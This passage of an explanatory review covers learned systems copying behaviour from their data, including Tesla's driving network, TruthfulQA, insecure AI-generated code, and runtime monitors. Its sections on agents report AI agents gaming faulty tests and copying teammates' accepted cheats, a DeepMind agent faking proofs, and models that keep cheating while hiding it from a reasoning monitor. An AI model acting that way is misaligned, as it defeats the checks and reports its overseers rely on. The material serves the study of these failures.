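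In the dossier, Tesla also uses a typicality argument to ask regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic makes a higher speed appropriate. It supports the request with 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was already over the detected limit. The car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, and no faster than the fastest nearby vehicle in 99.9 per cent.

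These results show that FSD speeds about as much as the drivers around it, or less, but not whether its speed is safe. If every driver passes a school at 40 mph where the limit is 20, a car travelling at 40 matches the other drivers but is still driving dangerously. On a highway, keeping pace with fast traffic may well be safer than obstructing it, but testing that would require collision rates at different speeds.

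### Teaching a car to stop

Tesla describes its network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans", which suggests that the company selects its training data. Musk similarly said in the 2023 demonstration that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. However, it is difficult to decide which recordings are good.

If engineers removed every recording that ends in a crash, almost all the rolling stops would stay in the training data. If a rolling stop leads to a crash once in a million times, a million recordings of rolling stops would lose about one example. The theorem that safe data give safe policies helps little here, because someone must first recognise the rolling stop as unsafe, and almost every recording of one ends without a crash.

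Developers could instead keep only the recordings in which the driver obeyed the law. At Elluswamy's rate, 5,000 of a million recorded approaches to a stop sign would remain. But selecting them requires an extremely accurate classifier. If it misclassifies 1 per cent of the rolling stops as full stops, 9,950 rolling stops will be included, making up two thirds of the selected recordings. For 95 per cent of the selection to be full stops, the classifier could misclassify no more than about one rolling stop in 3,800.

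Even a network trained only on recordings of drivers who stopped at stop signs could learn to stop for other cars and still ignore the sign, if most of those drivers stopped because another car was crossing. To prevent this, engineers would need enough recordings of people stopping at empty intersections, which are probably the rarest recordings.

Another method keeps all the recordings but gives more weight to the lawful ones. Each full stop must count 199 times as much as a rolling stop for full stops to make up half of the weighted data, and about 19,700 times as much for them to make up 99 per cent. The method relies on the few lawful examples being representative, because the weighting also magnifies any peculiarity in them. At the higher weight, a driver who stopped at the line to read a map would count as much as thousands of rolling stops.

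Selection and weighting both change the distribution that the driving network learns from. If a separate density model still scores actions against the original recordings, it will still give the full stop a probability of 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent threshold will block the full stop that the network has just learned to make. Engineers therefore have to apply the same correction to the density model. Its score then measures how close an action is to the driving they approve of, rather than to what people usually do. Kothari does not report which method Tesla used for its special training on stop signs.

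Designers can also write the rule into the software and have the rule override the network. This works even if lawful driving is rare in the data, but only if the car detects the sign and the designers have foreseen the exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through. A school-zone speed rule is harder to apply because the car must also determine whether the lower limit is in force.

A written rule can conflict with likelihood-based caution. Only 0.5 per cent of the recorded drivers stopped at the stop sign, so the 1 per cent threshold forbids stopping, even though the traffic rule requires it. A car that had to satisfy both would have no permitted action, so the designers must decide in advance that the traffic rule takes priority.

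Driving behaviour written in code can also be illegal, as Tesla's original rolling stop was. But because its engineers had written the function themselves, they could state exactly when the car would roll through a stop sign, and they could switch the function off. When a network has learned the habit from video, engineers can retrain it, but they then have to test at many intersections whether the car now stops.

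## Language models that repeat common falsehoods and insecure code

Nobody outside Tesla can check which habits its network copied from human drivers. Language models are easier to study because researchers can give them the same task thousands of times and change one detail at a time.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers its average loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70 per cent of web pages about broken mirrors say that breaking one brings bad luck, and 30 per cent say that it doesn't. If the model gives the myth a probability of *p*, its average loss is

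−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. The loss is then 0.61 nats. A model that gave the truth a probability of 99 per cent would have a loss of 3.23 nats, so training would push it back towards the myth.

Sampling from the trained model produces the myth 70 per cent of the time, and always picking the most likely answer produces it every time. A filter that blocks answers with a probability below 50 per cent blocks the truth and allows the myth. The myth can be the most likely answer even when most pages are right. If 40 per cent of pages repeat it in the same stock phrase, and the other 60 per cent state the truth in ten equally common wordings, the myth has a probability of 40 per cent and each true sentence only 6 per cent.

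### Questions that many people get wrong

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast this with ordinary errors, such as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that fits its training data better should make fewer ordinary errors of this kind but more imitative falsehoods.

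To test this, they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The table compares the best model, a GPT-3 whose prompt encouraged truthful answers, with one human participant, who had internet access and answered 250 of the questions.

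| Answers | Human (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 94 | 58 |
| True and informative | 87 | 21 |
| False and informative | 6 | 42 |

Because the questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-3, these figures do not measure how often it would mislead people in ordinary use. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17 per cent less truthful than one in the same family that was a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, while the largest repeated the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck.

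In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues calculated the likelihood each model gave to the true and false reference answers, and measured the share of the total that went to the true ones. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models again did worse.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the style of the questions, rather than popular myths, had misled the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models answered these versions more truthfully than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size, although nobody had used it to select the questions. These results are good but indirect evidence that the models imitate falsehoods in their training text, because they do not include a count of how often each falsehood appeared there.

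### What later training changed

Lin and colleagues expected *fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples or with human feedback, to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would. They were right that fine-tuning helps. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that base models score substantially below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the later training makes models more truthful. A KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the base model gives the truth a probability of 30 per cent, a model that always tells the truth can have a KL divergence from it of only about 1.2 nats.

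By 2025 the trend with size had reversed, and larger base models scored higher even without the later training. This may be because the web also contains many pages that debunk myths, and a larger model may be better at recognising a question that usually comes before a debunking. Newer models' training text may also have included the benchmark itself. The strongest model in the update, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably came close to human performance. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the benchmark is now less useful for ranking models than as a historical record.

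High scores on the multiple-choice version are also hard to interpret because the answers themselves contain clues. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from the University of Utah, found that 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones.

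The creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, matched where possible in format and length. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which they take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because random guessing gets 50 per cent with two options but only 17 to 20 per cent with the old version's five or six, so scores would tend to rise anyway. The human ratings of answers to the original open-ended questions are unaffected, because people judged each answer separately.

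### Insecure code

Programmers publish a great deal of code with security flaws, and models learn from it. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggests code as a programmer types. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues emphasise in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) that Copilot produces the most likely continuation of the existing code, which is not necessarily the best one. They gave it 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known type of weakness. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

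Copilot also gave each suggestion a confidence score, which one of its maintainers described as an aggregate of the token probabilities. Choosing by this score gave no protection in the main set of 54 unfinished programs, where 44 per cent of the top-scoring suggestions were vulnerable, the same share as among all suggestions. One task required code that uses a newly requested block of memory. A safe program first checks that the request succeeded, but all 24 of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable, and the top one scored 0.96 out of 1.

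Pearce and colleagues did not measure how common each flaw was in Copilot's training data, so they could only infer that Copilot had learned the flaws from that data. Asare and colleagues tested imitation more directly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code quality, reports that they had Copilot write code at points where human developers had once introduced a vulnerability, and that Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the later fix.

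Models have since become far better at writing code that works, but much of it is still insecure. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of web applications. The benchmark's attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each agent had to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. The agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1 per cent. So at least 65 per cent of each agent's working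 programs failed the security tests.

Wu and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities, so everyday code should be safer. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate of flaws, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1 per cent of files. Many files do nothing that an attacker could exploit, and automatic scanners miss some flaws, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

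Imitation is probably only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured code whose safety depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which records. An agent may fail in these cases because it doesn't know the policy, even if it has never seen the same mistake.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents also copy what they see while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

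In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The system labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. The table gives results for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The rows come from experiments with different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Cheated (%) |
|---|---|
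| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7 |
| Only honest work | 4 |
| An accepted cheat | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 |
| One unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions | 76 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34 |

The 94 per cent comes from teams whose members were free to cheat or not, so some of the difference could arise because a problem that tempts one agent also tempts the next. Vaid ruled this out as the main cause by planting cheats in the record. Cheating rose from 44 per cent among agents who saw no accepted cheat to 96 per cent among those who saw one. The 44 per cent was already high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, adding that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

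The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds.

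This network result is weaker evidence of contagion than the planted records. Eleven per cent is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, which means many of the first cheats must have had another source. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the gap between 44 and 2 per cent may partly reflect which problem the agents were working on.

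The same mechanism appeared outside a planned experiment in a swarm of 100 agents at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

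In such cases it is hard to tell whether agents picked up the habit from others or already had it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

### Does frequency in the context work like frequency in training?

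Nobody retrained Vaid's agents between conditions, so the change in behaviour must have come from the *context*, which is the text in front of the model. A language model predicts the next token from that text, which is evidence about the kind of document it is continuing. Suppose half of all projects are careful, with flaws in 5 per cent of their functions, and half are careless, with flaws in 80 per cent. Before seeing any code, a good predictor would give each function a 42.5 per cent chance of being flawed. After one flawed function, the project is almost certainly careless, and the figure rises to about 76 per cent. After one secure function, it falls to about 18 per cent.

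Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to write a database function that can be open to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Without another database function nearby, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers added a secure function above the gap Copilot had to fill, none of 18 were vulnerable, and when they added a vulnerable one instead, 17 of 18 were. The one example in the context influenced Copilot's suggestions more than whatever average it had learned from millions of examples.

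Current coding agents also copy insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was insecure. In a second test, agents had to add a new web application to a folder of unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 per cent on average, compared with having no existing applications. Types of flaw that could not occur in the new program had little effect, so the agents seem to copy specific patterns rather than general carelessness.

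The agents in Vaid's experiments, however, cheated more often than they would have by copying their teammates in proportion. When one of six teammates had cheated, proportional copying would have led about 17 per cent of agents to cheat, but 76 per cent did. When all six teammates had been honest and had failed the faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record, presumably because the failures showed that honest work would not pass.

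Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy accepted cheats. The cheat may act as permission, or it may supply a method that works. Agents copied the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But many also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second, so both probably contribute.

Habits that a model picks up from its context also fade more easily than habits it learned in training. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

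The effect of likelihood-based caution therefore depends on which text the score takes into account. Suppose a monitor blocks any action with a probability below 10 per cent. If it scores agents as though they were working alone, cheating has a probability of 7 per cent and is blocked. If it takes into account a shared record that contains an accepted cheat, that probability rises to 94 per cent, and the monitor allows cheating and blocks honest work.

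### Removing the data

If models learn bad behaviour from their data, developers could remove the examples. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the model's growing ability to attack software to security material in its *mid-training* data (used between the first general training and the final stages) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

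It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. The released version solved 81 per cent of these tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the removal. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

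The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it, so a model can learn many of those skills from ordinary code. K3.1 Pro also kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, since Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog describes it as a further-trained version of K3. Removing the material before any training might have had a larger effect.

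A false belief may be easier to remove than an ability like the one in this experiment. A model can work out how to attack a program from general knowledge of programming, but it cannot infer from general knowledge that people associate broken mirrors with seven years of bad luck. Engineers would still have to delete about 98 per cent of the pages that repeat the myth to raise the share of true pages from 30 to 95 per cent. They would also have to keep pages that quote the myth to refute it, which a crude filter would delete.

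### Filtering or further training

Further training has worked better than filtering the training data at reducing falsehoods. It needs only enough examples to change how the model answers, while filtering has to find nearly every bad page. Further training can also teach a model to answer that a popular belief is false, which requires the model to have learned about the belief.

Further training has not yet worked as well against insecure code. Wu and colleagues tested agents that had all received extensive further training, and most of the agents' working code was still insecure. If the training rewards code only for working, an insecure program that works earns the full reward. Developers can add attacks to the tests that determine the reward, and some researchers already train models with rewards for security.

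Filtering is unlikely to be enough either, because the models often recognise the flaws they write. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed their choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5 per cent of cases. A model that had never seen insecure code might copy fewer flaws from memory, but it might also be worse at noticing them in its current project.

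When Sun and colleagues prompted agents to be careful about existing code, the agents copied fewer flaws but still copied some. Agents told to follow the existing style copied more.

Training against cheating can lead models to hide it. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Differences in training may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model that resists bad examples in one setting may not do so in another.

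Developers can also change the context without changing the training data or the model. When one of six teammates had cheated, a single warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 to 12 of 80, and a second warning cut it to 2. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. No one has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

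## Runtime monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Learned systems can make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Some of these mistakes are copied from training examples, as when a language model repeats a common security flaw, but many were not learned from any example. Many runtime monitors, which check a system while it is in use, look only for unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that the system handles familiar ones correctly.

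Whether an input is unlike the training data and whether the system will get it wrong are separate questions. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs:

| Inputs | Correct answers | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A perfect novelty detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar inputs and nothing else. It catches 40 of the 85 errors, misses the other 45 and discards 60 correct answers. The detector is still worth having, because the error rate among accepted answers falls from 8.5 to 5 per cent. But 5 per cent is the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs, and no novelty detector can lower it. A perfect error detector would reject only the 85 inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

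### Perfect novelty detection on real pictures

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much the difference matters in practice. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar pictures: three with new classes, three with distortions (brightening, blurring or pixelation), and three with adversarial changes meant to cause errors. With two network designs, this made 54 tests. The researchers knew which set each picture came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count the errors it missed.

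New classes are the most favourable case for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier has no correct label for them, so every answer it gives is an error. Even so, in the median test with new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93 per cent of all errors, and the rest were mistakes on familiar pictures. In tests with distorted and adversarial pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

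These shares depend heavily on how common unfamiliar pictures are. If a classifier errs on 7 per cent of familiar pictures, about the rate for CIFAR-10 in these tests, and half of all pictures come from new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 93 per cent of the errors. If only one picture in 100 comes from a new class, it catches 13 per cent. A monitor can therefore score well on a benchmark with many unfamiliar pictures but miss most of the errors in a system that rarely receives them.

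It is also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unfamiliar. As Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 pictures in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38. A detector that rejects every brightened picture discards four correct answers for every error it catches at the first step. Researchers who build a test set have to choose how much change makes a picture "out-of-distribution", and a detector's score depends on that choice.

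The same problem affects the choice between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 tests, first on detecting unfamiliar pictures and then on detecting errors, and the two rankings differed. One method, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the network's internal features for the training pictures and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, which the novelty results alone would not have revealed.

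They recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, which takes no extra work when the test pictures already have labels. They also suggest fitting a monitor only to training pictures that the network classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a box that must include those outliers is much larger than necessary. Using information about correctness to leave such pictures out produced a small but consistent gain. The average share of errors caught by a simple box monitor rose from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in false alarms.

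A monitor also needs a threshold, which somebody has to choose before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned thresholds for 24 monitors against the same kinds of threat. The best thresholds came from tuning on examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Without such examples, adding eight other threats to the tuning data was no better than using familiar pictures alone, and by one measure it was worse. In 116 of 864 experiments, their first tuning criterion, a common one, produced thresholds that rejected every test picture. Published scores such as the AUROC don't reflect this difficulty because they average over all possible thresholds.

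### Detectors built from a classifier

All six monitors reuse the classifier's own features or outputs. Li and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of an aeroplane that passes for a cat, argue that such detectors cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs either. They divide the methods into two families.

The first family measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The usual score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance to the average features of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The training task didn't require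 separating cats from dogs, so the network's features didn't capture the difference.

Li and colleagues built an *oracle* to find out how much of the failure better scoring could repair. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, which no real detector has. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the features probably lack the information needed to separate them. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures from classes that ImageNet lacks as the unfamiliar inputs. Even with the largest network, which was pretrained on data from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might do better. Real detectors, however, did considerably worse than the linear oracle.

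Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the features that best separated a given unfamiliar dataset from ImageNet raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer choosing features would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

The second family of monitors treats uncertainty about the label as a sign of novelty. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and have more than one correct label, which makes a classifier uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers are also often confident about unfamiliar pictures. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures also accepted more than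 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

Uncertainty may still help catch errors, as it does in the reject option. An alarm on a familiar but ambiguous picture can be justified even though it counts as a mistake in a novelty test.

Li and colleagues also tried several popular fixes. They gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved most of its novelty scores, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10 per cent. Methods that measure uncertainty about the model itself rely on disagreement among plausible models, but those models agree more closely as the training data grows, even on inputs unlike the training data.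 In one experiment, detection got worse as data was added.

### Watching a runway detector

An aircraft that lands by camera has other sources of information besides the picture. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use this to separate three jobs that engineers often mix together:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks rules that engineers wrote in advance. Here it used the aircraft's position and angle to check that the approach was one the system was designed for.
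- A novelty monitor compares the input with the training data. Theirs measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- A model monitor looks for signs of error inside the network or in its output. Theirs drew boxes around the internal features of correct detections.

They trained a small network to find runways in 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. It erred on 20.2 per cent of the test images, by a strict standard for how closely the predicted outline must fit the runway. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last, calculated from the others, is the percentage of rejected images on which the network had erred.

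| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Novelty | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The last column shows that the novelty monitor did little better than chance. It rejected 19.1 per cent of the images and caught 4.1 points of error, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 3.9. The model monitor caught about as many errors with less than half the false alarms. Dario and colleagues take the fact that the three monitors together caught nearly half of all errors as evidence that they complement one another, but the monitors together also rejected four images in ten, most of which were fine.

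The researchers then added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the images. With the heaviest noise, the network erred on 81.6 per cent of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. The model monitor caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of images. With the lightest noise, the novelty monitor again caught every error, but it rejected 99.8 per cent of images, including nearly all of the 68 per cent that the network had got right.

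The novelty monitor could recognise a noisy image but not which noisy images would cause errors. It is still useful when clear and noisy images are mixed, because the network fails on most of the noisiest images and only a fifth of the clear ones. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but they conclude that the monitors reject too many good images overall for use in safety-critical systems. Their images were synthetic, and their novelty monitor was deliberately simple, so a better monitor might do more on ordinary images.

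### Robots that fail at familiar tasks

Robots allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can record failures and train a monitor on them. Several groups made this comparison in 2026 on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The density score they tested, LogpZO, comes from a model fitted only to successful runs. The main alternative, SAFE, learns from the robot's internal activity during both successes and failures.

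In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared the two with their own monitor of the same name. It also learns from failures, and it predicts what the robot's next movements will lead to. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A useless monitor scores 0.5. The first four rows are simulations with different robot models, and the last three are tasks for a real robot.

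| Setting | Density score | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.531 | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| π0 | 0.862 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| π0.5 | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.785 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.779 |
| Folding cloth | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
| Stacking plates | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| Picking cubes | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.800 |

The density score matches or beats SAFE in several rows and is nearly useless in two. Other methods that never train on failures did better. One of them, FIPER, combines the novelty of the camera image with uncertainty about the next action. It had the highest balanced accuracy of all in the OpenVLA and π0.5 simulations, at 0.808 and 0.815. But its warnings can come late, which leaves less time to prevent the failure. With OpenVLA, its first alarm came 81 per cent of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP, counting a missed failure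 as 100 per cent.

Density scores are especially unreliable when the robot gets a new task. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a density score with SAFE in simulation. The density score had an AUROC of 0.904 for telling failed runs from successful ones, close to SAFE's 0.930. When the researchers trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others, the density score's AUROC fell to 0.634, while SAFE's fell only to 0.896. This is probably because even successful runs of a new task are unfamiliar.

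On a real robot, the order was reversed. Averaged over six unseen tasks, with each moment scored separately, the density score reached 0.69 and SAFE reached 0.60. The test had only 20 runs per task, half of them failures, so neither figure is precise. Still, the result suggests that a monitor trained on failures can also depend on the particular failures it has seen.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor needs no examples of failure for training, and it beat both on the real robot's unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.81. It estimates from the robot's internal activity how far the task has progressed, and raises an alarm when that estimate falls too far behind the usual timetable. It did worst at pouring coffee beans, scoring 0.26 after training on all six tasks. The researchers suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the robot's actions are ordinary, and that the spill barely shows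 on camera. Chance spills are a plausible example of failure in familiar conditions, but they cannot fully explain the low score, because the monitor scored 0.84 on the same task when trained without it.

Monitors that follow a whole run seem to have an advantage over those that score one moment at a time. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) explains that a robot often fails through a series of related small errors, none of them remarkable, while a scene that looks different may cause no failure. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with one another and whether it is making progress. Sentinel caught more than 97 per cent of failures in Agia's tests. The plan check does not work equally well everywhere. On its own, it had a balanced accuracy between 0.546 and 0.721 in Liu and colleagues' tests on a real robot.

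Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, compared scores for single moments and for whole runs under the same stopping rule. They gave four robot models reworded versions of instructions that the models could already follow, and set each monitor to stop about 5 per cent of successful runs by mistake. A score for how far each moment was from successful runs caught 44 to 57 per cent of failures, depending on the model, while a monitor trained on failures caught 73 to 100 per cent.

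Their own method caught between 87 and 100 per cent of failures without being trained on any. It records which objects in the picture most influence the robot's next action, then compares the sequence with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed. In most of the failures it missed, the right object influenced the robot's actions, but the robot then fumbled it. These tests took place in simulation, and one of the four models failed only 11 times, so the upper figures are based on few cases.

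### Familiar objects in misleading combinations

Sometimes every part of an input is familiar and only the arrangement is strange. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Tesla cars whose driver assistance disengaged because a truck ahead was carrying unlit traffic lights. Other cars braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cameras worked, and the software correctly identified the traffic lights and the stop sign, but it did not account for the fact that a traffic light on the back of a truck does not control the road.

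If trucks appear in a tenth of recorded scenes and traffic lights in a fifth, a monitor that scores each object separately will not flag a truck carrying traffic lights. A monitor that scores arrangements could flag it, because traffic lights almost never lie on trucks. But it would also flag a truck carrying a piano or a garden shed, which a car can safely follow. Most rare combinations are harmless, so a monitor that relied on rarity alone would raise many false alarms.

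Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that assesses what the objects in a scene mean in combination. An object detector turns the camera image into a written description, and a language model checks whether anything in it could lead the vehicle to act unsafely. They tested this in simulated driving and on a robot that handles objects, and found that the language model's warnings largely agreed with human reasoning. The method depends on the description, so if it lists a truck and a traffic light but omits that the light is on the truck, the language model lacks the information it needs to identify the problem.

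Darwish and colleagues found that familiar words can mislead a robot in the same way. They combined the verbs and objects of a standard set of kitchen tasks into 87 new instructions, 24 of which were possible to carry out. None of the four robot models completed any of the 24. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. When an instruction mentioned the plate, it started moving the bowl, because its training included putting the bowl on the plate. When told to put the rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

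A monitor that checked only the robot's movements could easily miss the error in such a run, because the robot is carrying out a task it has practised many times. The error is that the movements don't match the instruction, so a monitor has to compare the two to detect it. Darwish and colleagues' method does this by checking whether the robot attends to the objects named in the instruction.

### Asking why the output arose

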